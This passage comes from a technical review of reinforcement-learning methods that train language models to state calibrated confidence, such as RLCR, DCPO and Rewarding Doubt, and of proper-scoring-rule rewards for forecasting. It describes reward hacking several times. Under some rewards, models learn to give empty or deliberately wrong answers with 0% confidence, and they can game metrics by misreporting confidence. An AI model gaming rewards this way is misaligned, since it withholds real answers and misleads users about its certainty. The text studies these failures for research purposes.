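The slope is positive for an overconfident model and the covariance is positive by assumption, so the product is negative and the directions oppose each other.

If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and states 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong, its average confidence is 84%. If training raises its accuracy to 50%, its average confidence rises to 85%, which is the conflict that the proof describes. But the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 44 points to 35. The proof does not capture this because it holds the accuracy target fixed when differentiating the calibration loss, even though the loss as defined compares confidence with the model's current accuracy. With squared error and the full derivative, the sign reverses, because accuracy rises at least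 as fast as average confidence.

The argument also fits poorly with the reward it was meant to explain. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, rewards each response for correctness minus its Brier loss. In the example, the Brier term subtracts 0.01 from the reward for a correct response and 0.64 from the reward for a wrong one, so it also favors correct responses.

Interference is more likely to come from RLCR applying a response's total reward to all of its tokens. If all eight responses in a group are correct, a correctness-only reward changes nothing, but RLCR reinforces the reasoning in whichever responses happened to end with higher confidence, even if that reasoning was no better. Dividing by the spread of the group's rewards would make these accidental differences count as much as real ones.

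### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), that makes sense for this reason whether or not their proof holds. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training rewards the tokens before the marker only for correctness and the tokens after it only for calibration, so a deliberately wrong answer gets no credit for making the confidence easier to get right. The separation isn't complete, because both kinds of token depend on the same weights.

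The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with eight responses per problem. These are averages over five sets of competition and textbook problems:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, no confidence requested | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only, confidence requested in testing | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

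The ECE in the first row is based on the probabilities of the response's tokens, and the ECE in the other rows is based on stated confidence. DCPO was about as well calibrated as RLCR and 4.3 points more accurate. The last row is the most direct evidence that separation helps, since removing separation lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled the ECE.

How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the comparison. It scored 3.9 points below the correctness-only model when that model didn't have to state its confidence, but only 0.9 points below when it did. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first gives the models different tasks and the second asks the correctness-only model for a confidence score that it wasn't trained to give. Some of the differences also rest on few problems. RLCR trailed by 7 to 10 points on the 2024 AIME, for example, but that is only two or three of the competition's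 30 problems. Still, RLCR averaged about 4 points below correctness-only training with both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, and about 3 points below it on programming.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found a smaller drop in accuracy with the same reward. It reports results for Qwen2.5-3B trained on four datasets, three of them split by difficulty. Across ten comparisons, accuracy ranged from 2.1 points below correctness-only training to 0.4 points above. Xuan and colleagues saw accuracy fall by ten points for models that used a search tool.

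Normalization may partly explain this, though the studies' models and tasks differ too much to be confident. The study with the small losses left out the division by the standard deviation. Ma and colleagues describe GRPO with the division and report that RLCR's stated confidences collapsed towards the extremes, which is what the division would produce. Nobody has yet run RLCR with and without the division on the same problems.

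### What DCPO's confidence reward elicits

DCPO's calibration reward is minus the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target:

−|q − target|, with target = λ × group accuracy + (1 − λ) × own grade.

Group accuracy is the share of the eight responses that are correct, and each response's own grade is 1 or 0. The main experiment used λ = 0.5.

With λ = 0, the reward is absolute error on a single grade, which favors reports of 0% or 100%. Ma and colleagues prove that a decoupled confidence report is honest at the optimum, but their proof requires a strictly proper scoring rule, which absolute error is not.

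Using group accuracy alone (λ = 1) mostly fixes this. The best report is then the median of the group's accuracy. For a question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time, the median number of correct responses out of eight is six, so the best report is 75%. Larger groups bring it closer to 70%. However, group accuracy describes the question and not the particular response, so a response with obviously wrong reasoning gets the same target as a careful one.

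The mixture with λ = 0.5 is still biased. Suppose again that p is 0.7 and that the model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. In a very large group, the target is 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85 for a correct response and 0.35 for a wrong one. Since 70% of responses have a target of 0.85, the median target, which is the best report, is 85%. In a group of eight responses, the best report is 81%. In a large group, a report between 25% and 75% is never optimal unless the success probability is exactly one half, in which case all reports in that range are equally good.

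Squaring the gap would remove this bias. The best report would then be the target's mean, which is 0.7 here for any λ. If the model can judge its individual responses, the mean is a mixture of the response's chance of being correct and the model's usual accuracy on the question. For example, if a response has a 90% chance of being correct and the model usually gets the question right 60% of the time, the best report at λ = 0.5 would be 75%. With a squared gap, the best report is the true 90% only at λ = 0, which gives the Brier loss.

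Group accuracy is meant to reduce noise. The slope of absolute error is +1 or −1 depending on a single grade, so its sign changes at random from one response to the next. Group accuracy is steadier, though with eight responses and p = 0.7 its standard deviation is still 0.16.

The results don't clearly show the predicted bias. ECE was 0.138 at λ = 0, 0.128 at λ = 0.5 and 0.209 at λ = 1, so λ = 0, the setting with the worst incentive, did nearly as well as λ = 0.5, which did best. But ECE is a weak test of this bias, because a model that stated only 0% or 100% and misjudged 14% of its answers would also have an ECE of 0.14. Accuracy rose from 58.7% at λ = 0 to 60.8% at λ = 0.5, which suggests that the steadier target helped training.

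### Sampling a confidence or differentiating the loss

Reinforcement learning samples a confidence number and learns from the reward for that number. When the loss is a known formula and the answer already has a grade, sampling isn't necessary. *ConfTuner* takes the model's probability πᵢ of writing each number i and minimizes the average Brier loss directly. The step it takes is

Σ lossᵢ × gradient of πᵢ = Σ πᵢ × lossᵢ × gradient of log πᵢ.

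The right-hand side is the step that REINFORCE takes with the Brier loss, averaged over the sampled numbers. Both methods therefore move the model in the same direction on average, but the direct one has no sampling noise. It also needs no group of responses, so it has no spread to divide by. However, it trains only the probabilities of the final number. It can't reward useful reasoning about uncertainty written before that number, because the program has to sample that text.

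The researchers trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, using one graded answer per question. Training took four minutes on four graphics chips. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | Average ECE | Average AUROC | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 | 36.2% → 33.2% |
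| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 31.6% → 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 29.0% → 28.6% |

All three models had the same loss with the same optimum, but Qwen remained badly overconfident on the kind of question it had trained on. Ministral and Qwen both used a scale from 0 to 9, so the scale can't explain Qwen's overconfidence. The researchers note that good calibration also depends on the data, the model's architecture and how optimization proceeds.

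The training questions also mattered. When Llama trained on grade-school mathematics instead, its ECE on mathematics fell from 0.13 to 0.08, but on HotpotQA it was 0.23 instead of 0.04. The loss never scored the choice of answer, but accuracy still fell in some cases, by as much as 5.7 points for Ministral on one dataset, because the same weights produce both the answers and the confidence. Llama sometimes omitted its confidence or repeated itself until the researchers added an ordinary fine-tuning loss.

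The reward "correct minus stated probability", introduced earlier for models that choose from a list of options, shows how much the method of optimization can matter. Let option A be correct with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3, and let the model pick A with probability r. Its average reward is

r(0.7 − r) + (1 − r)(0.3 − (1 − r)).

An honest r of 0.7 earns an average reward of 0, while 0.6 earns 0.02, the highest possible average. Maximizing this reward therefore favors underconfidence. But REINFORCE treats the subtracted probability as fixed, so it follows the Brier score, as shown earlier, and training settles at 0.7. An algorithm that searched for the highest average reward, for example by trying random changes to the weights, would settle at 0.6.

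*Narrow Decision Models* describes a case where such a reward is useful. An office that forwards a court letter to one department learns whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the office doesn't learn which one was. The choice between reinforcement learning and a supervised loss may matter less than a simple correction after training. For the decision model in *SanSi*, reinforcement learning lowered ECE by only 0.017 on average. Rescaling the supervised model's probabilities with a single factor, fitted on separate labeled questions, lowered ECE from 0.093 to 0.026.

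### Equally proper rewards with different penalties

Even with an unbiased algorithm, different strictly proper rewards can train models to behave differently. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* arranges a family of these rewards on a spectrum, according to whether they penalize overstating confidence more or less than understating it by the same amount. All of them give the highest expected reward for honestly reported confidence, and none rewards a deliberately wrong answer.

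The "Overconfidence-k" rewards put less weight on high thresholds than on low ones, and more so as k grows. The "Underconfidence-k" rewards do the opposite. At the far end is the reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which came up earlier as an average over penalty thresholds. For an answer with a success probability of 0.8, misreporting lowers the expected reward by these amounts:

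| Reward | Stating 90% | Stating 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Correctness − Brier loss | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.0219 | 0.0162 |
| q and q + ln(1 − q) | 0.0386 | 0.0189 |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B with these rewards and compared each model's average confidence with its accuracy. Models trained with rewards near the top of the table were generally more overconfident than those trained with rewards near the bottom. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, where many responses broke the required format. The labels are relative. On BigMath, another mathematics dataset, the Brier-based reward and the one in the last row left Qwen2.5-3B well calibrated, while Overconfidence-1000 left it only slightly less overconfident than rewarding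 correctness alone did.

Unfinished training is a more likely cause than limited ability. Limited ability can't fully explain why a model errs on the side with the smaller penalty. If a model can't distinguish questions with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and they are equally common, every strictly proper rule favors a report of 70% for both. The models start training overconfident, and Overconfidence-1000 penalizes a report of 90% in the table only a tenth as much as the Brier-based reward does, so it corrects them slowly. The spectrum therefore mixes two effects, the balance between the two penalties and their overall size.

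A heavier penalty can reduce accuracy. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the reward in the last row cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easiest third of the problems and from 42% to 29% on the hardest. As with the full Brier weighting in the search experiments, an overconfident model can earn more by giving up, even though this reward creates no incentive to answer badly at the optimum. If the model is right 40% of the time and always states 90% confidence, an attempt earns −0.48 on average, while giving up with 0% confidence earns 0.

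## Results on question answering and mathematics

Even with a proper reward and an unbiased algorithm, a model may still misstate its probability of success in practice, especially on questions unlike those it trained on. Researchers have tested this mostly on trivia, reading questions and competition mathematics, using open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Calibration usually improved a great deal on the kind of question used in training, often with little loss of accuracy, but it improved less on other tasks.

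### From target numbers to scoring rules

Early work used supervised training, which needs a target confidence for every answer. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Damani and colleagues describe the target as the model's observed accuracy. According to TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022), the training problems included questions with one right answer, such as 952 − 55. The test included multiplication and questions with many right answers, such as naming any number below 621. The model remained moderately calibrated on these new questions.

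Supervised training depends on how accurately the developer estimates each success probability, whereas a scoring rule needs only the grade. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used both methods in *SaySelf*. They first fine-tuned a model on summaries of how its sampled lines of reasoning disagreed, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward that Damani and colleagues identify as the Brier score. This reduced calibration error and maintained task performance.

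As an earlier section described, training with a Brier reward alone can destroy a model's accuracy. Damani and colleagues found that even a model already trained for correctness learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

RLCR, whose reward is correctness minus the Brier loss, avoids this collapse. In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and they removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would face varying uncertainty. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer.

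The researchers compared a model trained with RLCR to one trained only for correctness, which stated its confidence by completing a sentence they had begun. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model, a classifier, to predict whether the first model's answers were correct. They tested on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present and on six other question sets.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other tasks |
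|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only model, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness-only model, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Correctness-only model, classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model got 37% of the questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if its confidence were always 100%. A model with RLCR's accuracy and a constant confidence of 62% would have a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so about 0.13 of its improvement over the correctness-only model came from lowering average confidence to match accuracy, and about 0.03 came from giving higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be correct.

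RLCR's advantage over the classifier on HotpotQA was small, though the classifier requires running a second large model. RLCR's improvement over correctness-only training varied with the starting model. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for both models.

For mathematics, the researchers trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost without error. On three sets of problems, ECE was 0.26 after correctness-only training and 0.10 after RLCR, with accuracies of 72.9% and 72.7%. The classifier also had an ECE of 0.10, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

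These accuracy losses are much smaller than the roughly four points that Ma and colleagues found with the same reward. Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which fits the explanation in the previous section, but the tasks and models also differed.

When a model gave several answers to one question, weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. Wu and colleagues point out that calibration alone doesn't guarantee this improvement. If a model gives one right and one wrong answer to a question, with 50% confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences don't help to choose between them.

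### Whether writing about uncertainty helps

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write about its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip its uncertainty analysis and prompted the model trained only for correctness to write one.

| Model | Written analysis | Tokens per response | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
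| RLCR | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. However, the researchers trained the model with the analysis and removed the analysis only during testing. A model trained from the start to state a number straight after its answer might do better or worse.

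The researchers also tested whether the analysis contains useful information. They trained classifiers to predict correctness from either RLCR's responses, with the confidence number deleted, or the correctness-only model's responses. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with RLCR's responses, while one with 7 billion did about equally well with either. The analysis seems to state signs of error that a more capable classifier can find in the solution itself.

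On mathematics, RLCR's analyses were vague, so the researchers added a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning, using 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on other tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer slot. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from this formatting error.

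Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. Write q for confidence in the answer and r for confidence in the reasoning. They subtract a further amount from RLCR's reward:

0.4(q − r)² if the answer is correct

0.15r² if it is wrong.

The extra terms make the reward slightly improper. At a success probability of 0.5, the reports that maximize the reward are q = 0.47 and r = 0.34. The understatement in q is always less than 3 points, but r does not estimate the probability of any event, because no grader checks the reasoning.

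On six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged an accuracy of 56.9% with correctness-only training, 54.8% with RLCR and 56.5% with RL-ARC. The ECEs were 0.40, 0.22 and 0.18, respectively. With a Llama 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, RLCR lowered accuracy by 7.4 points and RL-ARC lowered it by 2.8.

The averages weight every set equally, regardless of size. On the two largest sets, Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly higher ECE with RL-ARC than with RLCR (0.06 against 0.03 on one, and 0.25 against 0.24 on the other). RL-ARC's advantage in average calibration must therefore come from the other four sets, three of which have only 30 or 40 problems.

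### Training only the confidence

A log score can replace the Brier score, but adding it to a correctness reward brings back the incentive to give up. With natural logarithms, an honest attempt earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above about 0.65. Below that, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial task in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. The model trained with the Brier version predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02, while the one trained with the log version almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. On HotpotQA, though, training with the log version did not lead to this behavior. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, even though invalid answers with 0% confidence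 would have earned a higher reward on many of the training questions.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive by separating the confidence from the answer, much as DCPO does. The model first writes its answer, which training then treats as fixed. Training rewards only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, using the log score. It counts 0 and 10 as probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite losses. Even so, a 10 scores better than a 9 on average only if the answer has at least a 98% chance of being correct.

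They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.35 | 0.59 | 63.1% |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.11 | 0.82 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.02 | 0.82 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.02 | 0.86 | 63.1% |

The probe, which reads the model's internal state, matched the trained reports on ECE. The reports ranked the answers better, however, and users can read them directly. Accuracy differs between rows mainly because each method used its own prompt. On questions with several right answers, where the model gave a confidence for each, training lowered ECE from 0.53 to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 25.5% to 24.8%.

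Damani and colleagues tried a similar design on HotpotQA. They took their model trained only for correctness and used the Brier score to train just its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point. The TriviaQA result shows that training the confidence alone can work well from a different starting point.

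### A small model and GPT-5

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the same reward as RLCR. They derived this reward by averaging over all thresholds for answering. Their main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 problems at least as hard as the hardest in the AIME competition. They also asked larger models to state their confidence, without training them. ECE here is smoothed, so it doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

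| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Smoothed ECE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness − Brier loss | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, PPO critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 52.7% | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

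The last column is the measure behind the paper's headline claim that the small model surpasses GPT-5. Suppose a model withholds every answer whose confidence is below a threshold. Wu and colleagues average the number of right answers it gives over all thresholds, do the same for wrong answers, and divide the first by the second. The gain is the logarithm of how much this ratio exceeds the ratio when the model always answers. An answer with confidence q passes a fraction q of the thresholds, so the formula simplifies to

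gain = ln(average confidence when right / average confidence when wrong).

The trained model was therefore about 2.2 times as confident when right as when wrong, and GPT-5 about 1.2 times.

The gain measures how much each model improves on its own baseline of always answering, so it doesn't show which model's answers are more reliable. GPT-5 still gives about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one, averaged over thresholds, while the small model gives about 1.5. The gain also doesn't measure calibration, since halving every confidence score leaves it unchanged.

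A model can raise its gain by misreporting. In the first section's example, where the model answers easy questions correctly with probability 0.9 and hard ones with probability 0.5, honest reports give a gain of 0.29. Stating 0% on all the hard questions raises the gain to 1.35.

The Brier scores give fairer support for the claim. GPT-5 scored 0.21, only 0.01 better than the 0.22 it would have scored by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every problem. The small model scored 0.16, which is 0.08 better than its equivalent baseline of 0.24. On these 100 problems, at least, the small model's confidence was a much better guide to which of its answers were right than GPT-5's was. But the small model had been trained to report confidence on mathematics, while the researchers had only asked GPT-5 to do so.

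The PPO critic did even better on most measures. PPO trains the critic to minimize squared error, which is equivalent to the Brier loss when the reward depends only on correctness. The critic's prediction at the end of a response is therefore a properly trained estimate of success that ordinary training already produces. However, the model's own text doesn't contain this estimate, so a developer has to keep and run the critic to get it.

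### Confidence in individual steps

Wu and colleagues also trained the model to give a confidence for each step of its final solution, because a single number doesn't show which part of a long solution is doubtful. Only the final answer was graded, so they combined the step confidences into one, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest, and applied the Brier-based reward to the result.

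If a model states 80% confidence in every step of a wrong ten-step solution, multiplying the values gives a good forecast of 11%, even though the individual values are overconfident. If the lowest value is used instead, the model must state 11% for at least one step to give the same forecast. Under either method, the model can maximize its reward without reporting its true confidence in every step. With the lowest value, for example, the other nine values don't affect the reward as long as they are higher.

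With GPT-5 judging each step on BeyondAIME, AUROC rose from 0.62 for the original model to 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the lowest value. But the lowest-value version's Brier score was still poor at 0.25, no better than if it had always stated 54% confidence, the share of its steps that were correct.

The critic can't fill this gap because it predicts the final grade. Its prediction falls when the model detects a contradiction, not at the earlier step where the mistake occurred.

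### Questions unlike the training data

RLCR's ECE averaged 0.21 on other tasks but varied widely among them. Damani and colleagues found an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA, where the model got only 12% of questions right. On CommonsenseQA, an easy multiple-choice test with 91% accuracy, RLCR's ECE was 0.30. The correctness-only model did better there, with an ECE of 0.09, because it always reported near-certainty, which is close to the actual accuracy on easy questions.

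If the model was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second. Its confidence was then higher on CommonsenseQA, where it was more accurate, but the difference in confidence was much smaller than the difference in accuracy.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained model on two other datasets. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

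Lee and Lee tested Qwen2.5-7B trained with RL-ARC by randomly shuffling its confidences among the test questions. On unfamiliar tasks, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.50 after correctness-only training, 0.27 with the shuffled confidences and 0.26 with the real ones. They take the difference between the last two scores as evidence that RL-ARC does more than spread confidence out. But that difference is small, and nearly all the improvement came from the overall distribution of confidence. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25 on any set of questions, slightly better than RL-ARC's real confidences.

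Wu and colleagues describe calibration as a transferable "meta-skill" because their model improved on SimpleQA after training only on mathematics. Smoothed ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.46 means it typically stated a confidence of around 50%. The critic ranked the answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.73, but its ECE was 0.67. The transfer was mostly a better ranking of the answers and a partial reduction in overconfidence.

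### Comparing the studies

The table shows the change from each study's baseline.

| Method | Model and training data | ECE, similar questions | ECE, other questions | Accuracy, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 63.0% → 62.1% |
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 72.9% → 72.7% |
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.11 (medical) | 63.1% → 63.1% |
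| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.56 → 0.18 | 0.82 → 0.46 (SimpleQA) | 36.1% → 39.5% |
| RL-ARC | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.40 → 0.18 | 0.50 → 0.16 | 56.9% → 56.5% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods because their baselines, grading rules and test problems differ. The baseline is a correctness-only model for RLCR and RL-ARC, and the original model for Rewarding Doubt. Wu and colleagues' row uses a correctness-only model on BeyondAIME and the original model on SimpleQA, with smoothed ECE for both. Answers on HotpotQA had to match the reference answer exactly, while Rewarding Doubt accepted answers that shared enough words with the reference. RL-ARC's mathematics average includes competition problems that the RLCR average leaves out, which helps explain why Lee and Lee measured an ECE of 0.22 for RLCR on mathematics and Damani and colleagues measured 0.10.

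Model size varies too little here to show a trend. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated their training with other models, the final ECE was 0.15 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.09 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B. The model family mattered at least as much as the number of parameters.

The mathematics of the incentives applies to models of any size, and the experiments make it plausible that a proper reward would reduce frontier models' overconfidence on questions with checkable answers. The experiments provide much less evidence about how large the gain would be. GPT-5 had a smoothed ECE of 0.16 on BeyondAIME when simply asked for its confidence, whereas the small model started at 0.63, so a frontier model may have less to gain. OpenAI has released newer models since that comparison.

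Good behavior in a small model also does not show that a flawed reward is safe to use on a large one. The log version of RLCR rewards giving up on hard questions, but Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to do so on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues believe that such reward hacking depends on the data and the size of the model, so a larger model might learn to give up.

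## Forecasting real events, including events the forecast can change

Forecasting is a more direct test of whether a model reports its true uncertainty than trivia or mathematics questions are. Those questions have settled answers, and the model reports its confidence in an answer it chose. If a user asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire by March 1, the model can't have memorized the outcome, because nobody knows it yet. Its whole response is a probability, so it has no separate answer to get wrong on purpose. The proofs for proper scoring rules also require that the forecast not affect the event, which is true of most forecasts. But a widely read forecast of a bank run may affect whether the run happens, and then an honest report can score worse than a dishonest one, even under a strictly proper rule.

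### Training on events that have already happened

Waiting months for each outcome would make training slow, so developers mostly use past events that happened after the model's training data ends, and show the model only news from before a cutoff date. Even then, a search can turn up the odds from a prediction market, where people bet on events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model can score well just by copying those odds.

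In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the Brier score as its reward. They trained it on about 100,000 yes/no questions, roughly a tenth of them from the prediction market Polymarket, and tested it on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. One version used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The other combined seven forecasts per question and used ReMax, which subtracts a baseline from each reward and also skips the division.

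| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, prompted | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The small model did slightly better than o1, but the market did far better than both. Simulated bets on every question still returned about 12%, so the trained forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked. Nearly all of that profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. With GRPO's usual division, 39.3% of forecasts fell in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% without it, which fits the bias described earlier.

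In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program had generated from news. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. Before training, its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

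When a question asks for a name, such as who will win an election, the model again chooses its own answer and could benefit from deliberately giving a wrong one. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) therefore added the Brier score to a correctness reward for such questions. The combined reward raised accuracy more than the Brier score alone did and led to equally good Brier scores. The model trained with it answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time.

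### Five proper rewards on the same questions

These experiments differ in too many ways to show which scoring rule works best. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one model that differ only in the rule. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events 7 to 90 days ahead, and tested it on 965 others. They trained every version for 200 steps, with eight sampled forecasts per question and no division by the standard deviation.

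The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two rules from the Beta family. A Beta rule weights each decision threshold t in proportion to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on thresholds near 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near 50%. Beta(1,1) gives the Brier score.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
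| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and AUROC, and the log-trained model had the best log score and ECE. Because 28.5% of the test events happened, always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. The original model beat that score by 0.018, and the two best trained models beat it by 0.039.

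Training clearly helped, with the Brier-trained model improving on the original by 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.012 to 0.031). The gap between the Brier-trained and log-trained models was only 0.0005, and it did not recur in a repeat with three random seeds for each reward. In the repeat, the average Brier score was 0.1651 for log training and 0.1662 for Brier training, and the average AUROCs were identical. The log-trained models still had lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), and all three had better log scores than any of the Brier-trained models.

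For yes/no forecasts, then, the log score looks at least as good a reward as the Brier score. Its incentive to give up on hard questions doesn't arise here.

Training on a scoring rule did not reliably give the best score on that rule. The Brier-trained model had the best spherical score, and the Beta(8,8) model did worse on its own rule than any other trained model. Beta(8,8) weights a 50% threshold over 1,000 times as heavily as a 10% threshold, so forecasts of 2% and 10% get nearly the same score. That probably explains the model's poor calibration on questions where most events don't happen.

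The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one, and so used more computation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of longer reasoning. All versions also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some rewards better than others.

A statistical model of the forecasts suggests that training with the Brier reward made them respond more to information about the outcome, while training with the log reward removed more random variation. This difference persisted across the repeated runs. Combining forecasts also reduces random variation. Taking the median of five improved the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

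### Better evidence or better reports

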